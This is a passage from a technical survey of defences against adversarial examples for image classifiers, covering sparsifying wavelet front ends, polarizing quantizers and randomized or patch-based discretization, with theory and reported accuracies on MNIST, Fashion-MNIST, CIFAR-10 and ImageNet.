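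An image that is exactly K-sparse in the basis comes out unchanged. A perturbation usually has components along all N patterns, so most of it should disappear if the attack can't change which coefficients are kept. Even then, an informed attacker can aim the perturbation at the patterns that are kept.

### When the attack cannot change which coefficients survive

The set of patterns whose coefficients the front end keeps is called the support. Let λ be the magnitude of the smallest kept coefficient, and M the largest l1 norm of any pattern in the basis. Marzi and colleagues prove that no perturbation within the budget ε changes the support of an exactly K-sparse image if

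λ/ε > 2M.

A perturbation e changes coefficient k by ψₖᵀe, whose magnitude is at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁ and therefore at most εM. After the attack, every kept coefficient has a magnitude of at least λ − εM. Every discarded coefficient was zero, so its magnitude is now at most εM. If λ is greater than 2εM, all the kept coefficients are still larger than all the discarded ones, and the front end makes the same selection.

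In the four-pixel example, the kept patterns ψ₁ and ψ₂ have an l1 norm of 2, and the other two have one of about 1.4. The smallest kept coefficient is 0.8, so the condition holds for any budget below 0.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that a single perturbation can shrink one coefficient and enlarge another, both by the maximum amount. In this example, no perturbation smaller than about 0.33 changes the support.

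The condition is easier to meet with localized patterns, which cover only a few pixels. A pattern that is constant over m pixels and zero elsewhere has entries of 1/√m, so its l1 norm is √m. Marzi and colleagues therefore expect wavelets to work better than a cosine basis, in which every pattern covers the whole image. On a 28-by-28 image, the constant pattern in a cosine basis has an l1 norm of 28, so at ε = 0.1 the smallest kept coefficient would have to exceed 5.6. In a Haar basis whose largest patterns cover blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, M is 4 and the smallest kept coefficient only has to exceed 0.8. A block of average brightness v has a coefficient of 4v, so every kept block must have an average brightness above 0.2.

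A wavelet basis doesn't guarantee a small M, though, because it has coarse patterns as well as fine ones. If the designer lets the coarsest pattern cover the whole image, its norm is 28 again.

The proof also assumes exact sparsity, which real images lack. If the largest discarded coefficient has magnitude d instead of zero, the same argument requires λ − d > 2εM. The coefficients of a real image tend to tail off gradually, so λ and d can be almost equal. Suppose they are 0.50 and 0.48. An attacker can reverse their order by lowering the first by 0.011 and raising the second by 0.011. The rebuilt image then loses a component of size 0.50 and gains one of size 0.491. A perturbation of l2 length 0.016 thus changes the rebuilt image by 0.70, so the front end greatly amplifies the perturbation at such points.

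Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared the supports of MNIST images before and after attack. The supports overlapped closely for most images. For the others, the attacker could distort the image considerably by shifting the support, but this often did not cause an error. The distribution of overlaps was almost identical whether the defence failed or succeeded, so support changes do not explain most of the failures.

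A smaller K makes λ larger and removes more of the perturbation, but it also removes more of the image.

### How much of the perturbation gets through

Suppose now that the support stays fixed. The front end then turns x + e into x + Pe, where P is the projection onto the K kept patterns, so Pe is the part of the perturbation made up of those patterns. A linear score changes by

wᵀPe = (Pw)ᵀe,

and the attacker in effect faces a classifier with weights Pw instead of w.

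An attacker who doesn't know about the front end uses e = ε · sign(w). Marzi and colleagues estimate the effect of this attack by treating the weights as independent random numbers, symmetric enough that both the weights and their signs average zero. Each kept pattern shifts the score by ε times the product of ψₖᵀsign(w) and ψₖᵀw. Expanding this product gives a term for every pair of pixels. Terms that pair two different pixels average zero, while a pixel paired with itself contributes its weight's magnitude times the square of the pattern's entry there. The squares of a pattern's entries add up to 1, so the product averages μ, the mean magnitude of a weight. All K patterns together shift the score by about εKμ, compared with εNμ without the front end, so the front end reduces the shift to about K/N of its original size. This holds in any orthonormal basis, localized or not.

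In the earlier example with 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the undefended shift was 3.92. With K = 16, it falls to about 0.08. The proof also bounds how much the shift varies across random sets of weights, and here the standard deviation is at most 0.03.

An attacker who knows about the front end uses e = ε · sign(Pw) and shifts the score by ε‖Pw‖₁. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the l1 norm of N numbers to √N times their l2 norm. The 784 weights have an l2 norm of 1.4, and projecting them onto 16 patterns reduces it to about 0.2, since a random vector keeps about K/N of its squared length. The l1 norm of Pw is then at most about 28 × 0.2 = 5.6, so the shift is at most about 0.56. This attacker keeps up to √(K/N) ≈ 0.14 of the original shift, compared with 0.02 for an attacker who doesn't know about the front end.

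How close the informed attacker comes to this limit depends on the basis. Suppose that each of the 16 kept patterns is constant over its own square block of pixels, and that the weights have random signs. The average shifts are:

| Pixels in each block | l1 norm of each pattern | Shift by the informed attacker | Share of the undefended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 3% |
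| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 49 | 7 | 0.45 | 11% |

The ignorant attacker averages 0.08 in every row. In the last row the 16 blocks cover the whole image, so the informed attacker can use every pixel. With single-pixel patterns, knowing about the front end gives the attacker no advantage.

Marzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each kept pattern adds at most ε|ψₖᵀw| · ‖ψₖ‖₁ to the shift, and this bound is exact when the patterns do not overlap. If the l1 norms of the patterns grow no faster than log N, the total is, with high probability, at most K times some power of log N, written polylog(N). The informed attacker then keeps a share of roughly K polylog(N)/N. For large images, this is much smaller than the Cauchy–Schwarz limit of √(K/N), but it is not very informative for an image of 784 pixels, for which log N is 6.7. With K = 16, K log N/N is 0.14, the same as the Cauchy–Schwarz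 limit, and K(log N)²/N is 0.9.

### Classifiers whose weights are not random

Both results assume that the weights are unrelated to the image's patterns. Training breaks this assumption, because a classifier learns to respond to differences between the classes, and many of those differences lie in the large coefficients. In the extreme case, w consists entirely of kept patterns, so Pw equals w and the front end does not reduce the perturbation's effect on the classifier's output.

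For example, let the weights for the four-pixel image be (1, 1, −1, −1), which is 2ψ₂. The image scores 1.6, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.4, with or without the front end and whether or not the attacker knows about it.

Retraining on sparsified images probably makes this more common. The weight vector of a linear support vector machine is a weighted sum of training images, so after retraining it contains only patterns that remain in at least one sparsified training image. Attenuation is still possible because sparsification leaves different patterns in different images. When the front end processes an image of a 3, it removes the weight on patterns found only in other digits. The amount removed depends on the dataset, and the random-weight theory cannot predict it.

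The weight that remains is not necessarily dangerous. The four-pixel classifier above withstands its attack without any attenuation, because its weights match the image and the score of 1.6 is four times the shift. For an exactly sparse image, wᵀx equals (Pw)ᵀx, so the weight that the front end removes contributes nothing to the score and could only have helped the attacker. Tanay and Griffin blame this kind of weight for tilted class boundaries.

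A large coefficient can still carry a fragile feature. Suppose a pattern that covers 16 pixels has a coefficient of 2.0 in one class and 2.3 in the other, and the classifier relies on that difference. The front end keeps the coefficient in both classes because it is large. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change it by 0.4, enough to make either class look like the other. Sparsification protects only against perturbations in patterns that the image doesn't use, so non-robust features in the patterns it does use remain vulnerable.

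### A linear classifier of 3s and 7s

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues first tested the front end on a linear support vector machine that tells MNIST 3s from 7s. They used an orthonormal wavelet basis called Daubechies-5 and kept 2% of the coefficients, or about 16. Without an attack or a front end, the classifier's accuracy was 98.64%. With ε = 0.1 the results were:

| Attacker | No front end | With front end |
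|---|---|---|
| Knows only the classifier (semi-white-box) | 0.25% | 98.37% |
| Also knows the front end (white-box) | 0.25% | 95.37% |

The informed attacker does more damage, as the theory predicts, but not much more. Marzi and colleagues had earlier reported 97.31% and 94.62% with a different wavelet. Their budget of 0.25 equals 0.125 on the usual scale, because they scaled pixels from −1 to 1.

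When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues kept more coefficients or raised the budget, the white-box attack became weaker than the semi-white-box one. As with Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles, this was a sign of a badly aimed attack. The white-box attack had computed P from the original image, but the perturbation was now large enough to change the support, and the attack was targeting what they call the "wrong subspace". They corrected this by recomputing the support from the perturbed image and repeating the attack:

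eₜ₊₁ = ε · sign(Pₜw),

where Pₜ is the projection onto the patterns that the front end would keep for x + eₜ. This version was stronger in that range. They consider the range unimportant in practice, because keeping many coefficients attenuates too little and large perturbations are visible.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the front end from that of retraining on sparsified images. Retraining alone can help a little, as it seems to have done for ME-Net.

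### A convolutional network under stronger attacks

For all ten digits, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The front end kept 3.5% of the coefficients, or about 27, in another orthonormal wavelet basis, Coiflet-1. It lowered clean accuracy from 99.31% to 98.97%. The argument for attenuation here applies to the weights of the locally linear model, so it depends on few units flipping.

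An attack through the front end needs its gradient, and they computed this in three ways:

- **Slope 1.** This is BPDA with the identity function.
- **Projection.** The attacker projects the gradient onto the patterns kept for the current image. As long as the support stays fixed, this is the exact gradient.
- **Refined projection.** The attacker estimates which patterns the front end will keep after the next step and projects onto those, repeating the estimate 20 times within each step.

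The table shows accuracy under each attack at ε = 0.2. Momentum FGSM is an iterative attack in which each step keeps part of the direction of the previous steps.

| Attack | No front end | Slope 1 | Projection | Refined projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally linear, one step | 28.43% | 82.02% | 86.08% | 78.27% |
| FGSM | 42.01% | 85.35% | 88.18% | 85.84% |
| Locally linear, iterative | 7.36% | 76.00% | 77.27% | 74.38% |
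| Iterative FGSM | 6.34% | 74.97% | 79.88% | 75.33% |
| Momentum FGSM | 6.99% | 74.79% | 73.55% | not run |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 5.12% | 64.62% | 65.48% | 61.04% |

The crude approximation did more damage than the exact gradient in five of the six attacks. If the support never changed, we would expect the opposite, because the projection would give the best attack direction. A likely explanation is that the exact gradient is zero along every discarded pattern. An attack that follows it does not directly increase a discarded coefficient, even when a small increase would move that coefficient into the top K and abruptly change the rebuilt image. Treating the slope as 1 puts some of the perturbation into those coefficients, and the refined projection accounts for the change in advance. The front end thus masks gradients slightly, as a quantizer with flat steps does.

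Few handwritten digits are likely to satisfy the support condition at this budget. In the Haar basis with 4-by-4 blocks, all 27 kept coefficients would have to exceed 1.6, which requires an average brightness above 0.4 in every kept block.

Random restarts mattered more than the choice of gradient. Iterative FGSM with slope 1 levelled off at about 75% accuracy after 100 steps with step sizes of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and running 1,000 steps changed almost nothing. PGD with 100 random starting points reduced accuracy to 61.04%. Random starts may help by flipping many ReLU units at once, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest, or by changing which coefficients the front end keeps.

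The result depends so strongly on restarts that it may well fall further with more of them. All the attacks also rely on gradients, so a gradient-free search such as Square would be a natural next test of a front end whose output can change abruptly. The 61.04% figure is therefore an upper bound, and possibly a loose one. In the group's earlier workshop paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported 84.04% at the larger budget of 0.25 but used only single-step attacks, which shows how much the choice of attack matters.

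### What the Carlini–Wagner result means

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, measured in l2 norm, that causes an error. The attack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.92%. They do not count this as a failure of the defence, because 94.18% of the perturbed images had at least one pixel changed by more than 0.2.

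Their interpretation is correct for the l-infinity budget. The attack has no limit on the length of the perturbation, so it can overcome attenuation by using a longer one. Nothing makes it spread the change evenly over the pixels, either. At most 5.82% of the images were misclassified within the budget, so as an l-infinity attack it is far weaker than PGD.

For the same reason, the result is not evidence that the front end is robust. An attack that ignores a per-pixel limit doesn't test whether some other perturbation within that limit would work. The result does show that perturbations remain available to an attacker who can change a few pixels strongly. Under an l2 budget and random weights, the informed attacker keeps √(K/N) of the shift in any basis, or 0.19 when K/N is 3.5%, so localized patterns give no extra protection.

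### Larger budgets and colour images

In his doctoral thesis, Gopalakrishnan (2020), in *Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning*, compared the front end with adversarial training on the same MNIST network. Both faced PGD with 100 steps and 100 restarts:

| Budget | Front end | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.18% | 95.83% |
| 0.2 | 61.04% | 92.95% |
| 0.3 | 13.15% | 90.57% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, the front end is nearly as good as adversarial training, but one provable defence in the thesis guarantees 96.33% accuracy at that budget, which is higher than the front end's accuracy under attack. At 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, the front end offers almost no protection.

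The collapse at 0.3 is also hard to reconcile with the random-weight theory. If the front end let through at most 0.19 of an informed attacker's shift, a budget of 0.3 with it would be equivalent to about 0.06 without it. Either the undefended network already misclassifies 87% of digits at 0.06 or, more likely, the front end attenuates much less than the theory predicts. Gopalakrishnan notes that the theory covers only small perturbations and concludes that sparse projections alone, especially in an off-the-shelf basis, are not "nonlinear enough" to separate the image from a large perturbation. With a fixed support, the front end is a linear map, so it scales down a perturbation but has no threshold below which it removes one completely.

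Gopalakrishnan also trained networks adversarially behind the front end. At 0.2 the combination reached 80.07% accuracy, better than the front end alone but worse than the 92.95% for adversarial training alone. Adding the front end did improve accuracy when the attack was stronger than the one used in training. When networks were trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.2, accuracy was 69.04% with the front end and 35.65% without it.

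CIFAR-10 was harder. Gopalakrishnan separated each image into one brightness and two colour channels, and kept 3.5% of the brightness coefficients and 1% of each set of colour coefficients. On a 32-layer residual network, with a budget of 2/255 and 1,000 steps of PGD, the results were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 11.32% |
| Front end | 62.30% | 39.60% |
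| Adversarial training | 88.63% | 66.82% |
| Both, with a milder front end | 88.02% | 67.21% |

The front end reduced clean accuracy by 29 points, compared with a third of a point on MNIST, because photographs are much less sparse than digits in a wavelet basis. The perturbations were also limited to only a quarter of the usual 8/255. In the combined defence, the front end kept half of the brightness coefficients and a quarter of the colour ones, so it could filter out little. The gain of 0.4 points over adversarial training is within sampling error for 10,000 test images.

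### Sparse recovery from attacks on a few pixels

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) uses sparsity against a different attacker, who can change only t pixels but by any amount. This limit is called an l0 budget, and it describes attacks such as stickers on road signs. Keeping the largest coefficients does not work here, because a single extreme pixel produces large coefficients in many patterns.

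Bafna and colleagues therefore estimate the image and the corruption together, in repeated rounds. In each round, they subtract the previous estimate of the corruption from the input and keep the k largest cosine coefficients of the result as the new estimate of the image. They also subtract the previous estimate of the image from the input and keep the t largest pixel differences as the new estimate of the corruption.

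This method needs spread-out patterns, whereas the l-infinity front end needs localized ones. An l-infinity attack can change a coefficient by at most ε times the pattern's l1 norm, which is small when the pattern covers few pixels. An attack that changes t pixels by up to 1 each can change a coefficient by at most t times the pattern's largest entry, which is small when the pattern covers many pixels. An image made from only a few spread-out patterns also can't be mistaken for a few corrupted pixels.

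Bafna and colleagues note that no algorithm can recover the coefficients well under l-infinity noise. A faint cosine wave can fit within an l-infinity budget and is sparse, so a sparse image with such a wave added cannot be distinguished from an unperturbed sparse image. This result does not contradict the theory behind the wavelet front end, which is meant only to limit how much of the perturbation passes through.

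On Fashion-MNIST, an attack that changed 30 pixels reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the recovery method restored it to 83.1%. A Carlini–Wagner attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible reduced accuracy to zero on both Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, and recovery restored it to 85.7% and 72.8% respectively. In the Carlini–Wagner tests, Bafna and colleagues gave the defence the number of pixels the attacker had changed in each image.

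They also prove that the method recovers the image's main coefficients accurately if t is at most some constant times N/k. The constant in their proof is so small that, for a 784-pixel image, k times t can be at most about 3. They used k = 40 on MNIST, so the guarantee does not cover even one changed pixel.

None of the attacks Bafna and colleagues tried took the recovery step into account. They thought it unclear how an attacker would do so, since they regarded the defence as non-differentiable, and they proposed random starting values as a further safeguard. Tramèr and colleagues found that every step was differentiable. They were suspicious of the claim of over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, because other researchers had shown that changing 25 pixels can alter how people read a digit. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the recovery step and the classifier together,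 it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to cause an error, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

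## Polarizing front ends: separating values, then quantizing them

A sparsifying front end removes small coefficients but passes large ones on intact, along with any perturbation they carry. Bakiskan and colleagues designed the polarizing front end to fix this. They explain the problem with a filter whose output is a = wᵀx, and a rule that discards an output if a perturbation alone could have produced it:

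f(a) = 0 if |a| ≤ ε‖w‖₁, and f(a) = a otherwise.

If ‖w‖₁ is 1 and ε is 0.1, an attacker can move an output from 0 to at most 0.1, and the rule sets it back to 0. But the attacker can also move an output from 0.8 to 0.9, and the rule leaves that change intact. Near the cutoff, the rule can enlarge the change. A clean output of 0.09 becomes 0, but if the attacker raises it to 0.19, it stays at 0.19, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 0.19.

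Polarization separates the outputs into clusters far enough apart that no perturbation within the budget can move an output from one cluster to another. A quantizer then replaces every output in a cluster with the same fixed value, so the perturbation no longer passes through in large outputs.

### Gaps that a perturbation cannot cross

Suppose a filter's clean outputs fall into L clusters, and the gap between neighbouring clusters is always wider than 2ε‖w‖₁. Place a threshold in the middle of each gap, c₁ < … < c_{L−1}, and quantize with

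f(a) = ½ [sign(a − c₁) + … + sign(a − c_{L−1})].

Bakiskan and colleagues state in a proposition that this quantizer eliminates any perturbation within the budget. A perturbation e changes the output by wᵀe, whose magnitude is at most ε‖w‖₁. Every clean output is more than ε‖w‖₁ from the nearest threshold, because the thresholds lie in the middle of the gaps. The attacked output is therefore on the same side of every threshold as the clean one, so f gives the same value for both.

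The gap is the distance between the nearest edges of the clusters. If ‖w‖₁ is 1 and two clusters centred on 0 and 1 each extend 0.3 towards the other, the gap is 0.4 and the guarantee holds only for budgets below 0.2.

When every filter meets the condition, the classifier receives the same input with and without the attack, so its output can't change. Unlike the theory of the sparsifying front end, this result needs no assumptions about random weights or how many ReLU units flip.

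The simplest filter copies a single pixel. If every pixel is either black (0) or white (1) and the threshold is 0.5, the quantizer removes any perturbation that changes each pixel by less than 0.5. A smaller perturbation can flip a grey pixel. Lowering one from 0.6 to 0.49 switches the output from white to black, so a change of 0.11 becomes a change of 1. How well the defence works therefore depends on how many filter outputs lie close to a threshold.

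A filter can also meet the condition without being useful. If all its outputs fall in one cluster, no attack can change the quantized value, but that value carries no information about the image.

### Why the learned filters resemble single pixels

Bakiskan and colleagues divide each output by the l1 norm of its filter, giving z = wᵀx/‖w‖₁. For pixels between 0 and 1, z lies between −1 and 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can change z by at most ε, whatever the weights. All filters can therefore share the same thresholds, and an attack can push an output across a threshold only if the output lies within ε of it.

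This normalized output is a weighted average of the pixels, in which negative weights count against positive ones, so extreme values are rare. The output reaches 1 only if all the filter's positive weights fall on white pixels and all its negative weights fall on black ones. If the positive and negative weights balance, the output is 0 on any patch of uniform brightness. A 5-by-5 filter with random weights, equally likely to be positive or negative, typically gives an output of only about 0.2 in magnitude on a completely white patch. Before training, the outputs therefore cluster around zero, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change them by more than their usual size.

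Averaging pixels also fills the gaps between clusters. The mean of two black or white pixels can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and these values are far enough apart only for perturbation budgets below 0.25. The mean of 25 such pixels can take 26 values, spaced 0.04 apart, so the limit falls to 0.02 if all of them occur. A filter that copies one pixel keeps the full distance between black and white.

This probably explains why the filters Bakiskan and colleagues trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both look much like single pixels. Mądry and colleagues had seen similar filters in the first layer of adversarially trained MNIST networks.

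### Three stages of training

Bakiskan and colleagues train with the usual cross-entropy loss plus λ times the average of a penalty B(z) over all the filter outputs. They call the penalties bump regularizers, because each has a peak that pushes outputs away from it. Training has three stages, each with 20 passes through the data:

1. They train the filters and the classifier together, without a quantizer. The penalty is B₁(z) = exp(−z²/2σ₁²) with σ₁ = 0.35, which pushes outputs away from zero and towards −1 and 1.
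2. Once the outputs are spread fairly evenly, they switch to B₂(z) = exp(−(z − c)²/2σ₂²) + exp(−(z + c)²/2σ₂²) with σ₂ = 0.15. It pushes outputs away from the thresholds c and −c and into clusters around −1, 0 and 1.
3. They freeze the filters, drop the penalty and insert the ternary quantizer f(z) = ½ sign(z − c) + ½ sign(z + c), whose output is −1, 0 or 1. The classifier then trains on the quantized values.

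The threshold c is 0.5 for MNIST and 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST. While a penalty is in use, λ rises gradually from 0 to 1.

Starting with B₂ would achieve little on MNIST. At z = 0 and c = 0.5, B₂ is only 0.008, compared with about 1 at a threshold, so the initial outputs around zero would already keep it low. The quantizer would then turn nearly all of them into zeros. B₁ first spreads the outputs out so that B₂ can separate them.

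Neither penalty enforces the condition in the proposition. On MNIST, with c = 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, any output with a magnitude between 0.2 and 0.8 is at risk, and the penalty only makes such outputs less common on average. A filter that copies one pixel can't help with grey pixels. Larger weights would increase the contrast and the perturbation by the same factor, and the normalization cancels both increases.

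### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Bakiskan and colleagues attacked the quantizer using a differentiable substitute. They tried several and kept the identity function, which produced the strongest attacks. BIM ran for 20 steps, and PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

| Data and budget | Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | None | 99.4% | 21.9% | 0.47% | 0.00% |
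| | Adversarial training | 97.5% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| | Polarizing front end | 99.1% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 70.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | None | 91.6% | 19.7% | 1.49% | 0.11% |
| | Adversarial training | 83.8% | 77.9% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| | Polarizing front end | 87.3% | 69.4% | 54.9% | 44.5% |

The polarizing front end loses less clean accuracy than adversarial training and needs no attacked images in training. It is also far more robust than the sparsifying front end, for which Gopalakrishnan measured 13.15% accuracy on MNIST at the same budget, using an attack with more restarts. Under PGD, however, its accuracy is lower than that of adversarial training by 16 points on MNIST and 30 on Fashion-MNIST. Bakiskan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect polarization, which lets some of the perturbation through.

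Much of the difference between the two defences appears only under stronger attacks. Switching from BIM to PGD lowers accuracy on MNIST by 15.7 points for the front end and 3.3 for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, the drops are 10.4 and 1.5 points. The quantizer makes the loss change in steps, and the starting point probably determines which steps a gradient attack finds. The accuracies under PGD could therefore be loose upper bounds, as with the sparsifying front end.

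Bakiskan and colleagues do not report testing gradient-free search, perturbations transferred from another network, or whether more restarts would lower the accuracy further. An attacker could also search directly, without gradients, for the combination of outputs to push over their thresholds. They have made the code public, but no other team appears to have published a test of this front end.

Their results also need comparing with those of a simpler defence, a single-pixel filter followed by a threshold at 0.5, which rounds each pixel to black or white. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested such rounding in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, at the same budgets, using 100 attack steps and a smooth approximation of the quantizer. With a classifier retrained on rounded images, accuracy under attack was 80.9% on MNIST and 41.4% on Fashion-MNIST.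 Choosing the two grey levels to suit the data raised the Fashion-MNIST figure to 51.5%. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.1%, the same as with the polarizing front end.

The attacks differ, and Chen and colleagues do not mention restarts, so these figures don't show which defence is stronger. Still, they leave little reason to think the learned filters improve on plain rounding for these datasets.

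Rounding can also be placed in front of an adversarially trained network. On MNIST this raised accuracy under attack from 92.7% to 97.3% without retraining, but on Fashion-MNIST it lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 66.5%.

### Counting the pixels that can switch

The proposition applies only when no output can switch clusters. Chen and colleagues' certificate also covers images where a few pixels can switch. For each pixel, they list every level the quantizer might output after an attack within the budget, then run the classifier on all possible combinations. If it classifies every combination correctly, no such attack can succeed on that image.

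With m pixels that can each take two levels, there are 2ᵐ combinations, so the method works only if m is small. Chen and colleagues gave up on an image when m exceeded a limit of between 25 and 30. For a network as accurate on clean images as their adversarially trained one, they certified 96.4% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1, 69.0% at 0.15 and 4.3% at 0.3. The last figure is low mainly because 95.7% of images had too many combinations to check. They found a combination that caused an error in only 0.02%.

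The same calculation, with filter outputs in place of pixels, would give a true lower bound on the polarizing front end's accuracy, but Bakiskan and colleagues do not report one.

### Why photographs do not form separate clusters

MNIST suits quantization because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. In the median image, an attacker can change the quantized value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels. Chen and colleagues asked whether a better choice of quantization levels could similarly limit an attacker on photographs.

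They wanted a codebook (the set of colours that the quantizer may output) whose colours were far enough apart that an attack couldn't turn one into another, but still represented the images well enough for a classifier to remain accurate. One of their methods repeatedly picks the most common colour in the training set and removes all similar colours from consideration. Another, k-medoids, chooses the colours that minimize the total distance from each pixel to its nearest chosen colour.

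Both properties are possible if every pixel is a slightly noisy copy of one of a few distinct colours. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any two of these colours. Suppose the noise moves a pixel by at most Γ/8, each codebook colour is less than Γ/16 from the true colour it represents, and the attacker moves the pixel by less than 5Γ/16. The attacked pixel is then less than Γ/2 from its own codebook colour, since the three bounds add up to Γ/2. A similar sum shows that every other codebook colour is more than Γ/2 away, so the quantizer still maps the pixel to the right colour.

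CIFAR-10 is very different. Its training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, which form a continuous cloud that is densest along the line of greys from black to white. The method that favours common colours therefore picks greys, which represent strong colours badly and aren't well separated from their neighbours.

More levels reproduce a photograph better but also add thresholds. The table shows this for CIFAR-10 with k evenly spaced levels per colour channel and a classifier retrained on the quantized images. The perturbation budget ε is 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The second column gives the share of colour values, roughly 2ε(k − 1), that an attacker could push over a threshold if the values were spread evenly.

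| Levels per channel | Values at risk | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 80.4% | 46.4% |
| 8 | 11% | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| 16 | 24% | 94.2% | 13.8% |
| 32 | 49% | 94.8% | 6.1% |
| 256 (no quantization) | – | 95.0% | 4.2% |

Even with two levels, where perhaps 50 of the 3,072 values are at risk, the attack removed 34 points of accuracy. Codebooks fitted to the data did no better. With 300 colours chosen by k-medoids, accuracy was 93.9% on clean images and 17.1% under attack. For adversarially trained networks, quantization changed accuracy at 8/255 by less than two points at best.

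Bakiskan and colleagues hoped to find filters whose outputs are polarized even when the pixels are not, and left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as open problems. This is difficult with natural images because neither of the obvious kinds of filter leaves an empty gap in its outputs for a threshold. Filters that average neighbouring pixels give a continuous range of brightness values. Filters that take differences between neighbouring pixels give values close to zero in smooth areas and larger values at edges, and these larger values become gradually rarer as their size increases.

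### Adding noise before the quantizer

If some pixels must lie near a threshold, adding randomness can at least make the result of crossing it less predictable. In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) choose a small set of colours from a noisy sample of the image's own pixels. They then add Gaussian noise to every pixel and replace each noisy pixel with the nearest of these colours. The palette suits each image, and a small change to a pixel alters only the probability that it receives each colour.

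For example, the MNIST setting uses fixed levels of 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Raising a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its chance of becoming white from 50% to 75%. Raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.1 increases that chance from 0.04% to only 0.4%, so pixels near a level remain stable.

Zhang and Liang derive a certificate from the KL divergence D, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are those of the quantized image with and without the attack. Let the margin be the probability that the classifier gives the right answer, minus the probability of its most common wrong answer. They prove that

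margin under attack ≥ clean margin − √(2D).

A majority vote over enough random runs is therefore very likely to be right if D is less than half the square of the clean margin. Since no margin exceeds 1, this condition can hold only if D is below 0.5.

Noise alone falls far short of this. With a budget of 0.1, each pixel can contribute 0.22 to D, and 784 pixels contribute 174. After quantization to fixed levels, a black pixel contributes only 0.0025, but 784 black pixels still contribute 1.9, and a single pixel at 0.5 contributes 0.14. Zhang and Liang get a useful certificate on MNIST by first shrinking the image, which at this budget means 7 by 7 pixels. Their certified accuracy is then always higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, which has far more pixels, the certificate is useful only for budgets below a tenth of a brightness level on a 255-level scale.

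Their attack uses a smooth weighted average in place of the choice of the nearest colour, and EOT to deal with the noise. On MNIST at 0.1, the defended network had an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 12.0% without the defence. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with only 10 attack steps, the results were:

| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
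| Noise and quantization | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At the smallest budget, noise alone did as well as the full defence, and quantization helped only at the larger budgets. Without noise, accuracy was very low. The defence also slightly reduced the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, although Chen and colleagues found that plain rounding could improve networks of this kind.

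*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports a similar pattern for a related defence, which adds noise before reducing the number of colour levels. On 100 ImageNet images, an adaptive attack with an l2 distortion below 0.02 caused high-confidence errors against every deterministic defence tested. Against the randomized version, the attack needed a distortion of more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the amount of noise, so randomness made the attack harder but didn't stop it.

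### Quantizing patches instead of pixels

Nobody appears to have published a polarizing front end for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Bakiskan and colleagues moved on to ternary sparse codes. The closest later attempt on harder images is *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023), which extends randomized discretization from single pixels to small patches.

They first tested the original method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Increasing the number of colours per image from 10 to 25 lowered accuracy under attack from 19.8% to 2.2% and raised clean accuracy from 82.6% to 86.3%, the same trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 94.6% at a budget of 0.24 but only 62.1% at 0.32.

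Dong and Mao's own method replaces each noisy patch with the nearest of k typical patches from the same image. The better version uses overlapping patches and sets each pixel to a weighted average of its values in all the patches that cover it. They argue that patches have more structure than single pixels, so the typical patches should be more stable under attack. On CIFAR-10, using 4-by-4 patches and an ordinarily trained classifier, they report 77.6% accuracy on clean images, 68.0% under perturbations of size 8/255, and 62.0% at 16/255. In their tests, adversarially trained networks of the same architecture reached at most 58.7% at 8/255 and 32.2% at 16/255.

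The condition in the polarization proposition also applies to patches. A patch p is nearer to centre c₁ than to centre c₂ exactly when (c₁ − c₂)ᵀp exceeds a threshold, so the difference between the centres acts as a filter w. A patch whose filter output lies within ε‖w‖₁ of the threshold can switch centres, just as a grey pixel can switch values. Quantizing patches therefore helps only if they form better-separated clusters than pixels do, and Chen and colleagues expect their negative argument to extend to patches.

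Dong and Mao's attack gives little evidence for or against the defence. They ran PGD for 20 steps and don't describe using BPDA or EOT, although the defence is non-differentiable and random. Accuracy also fell by only six points when the perturbation budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, which suggests the attack was failing.

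## Overcomplete sparse codes on natural images

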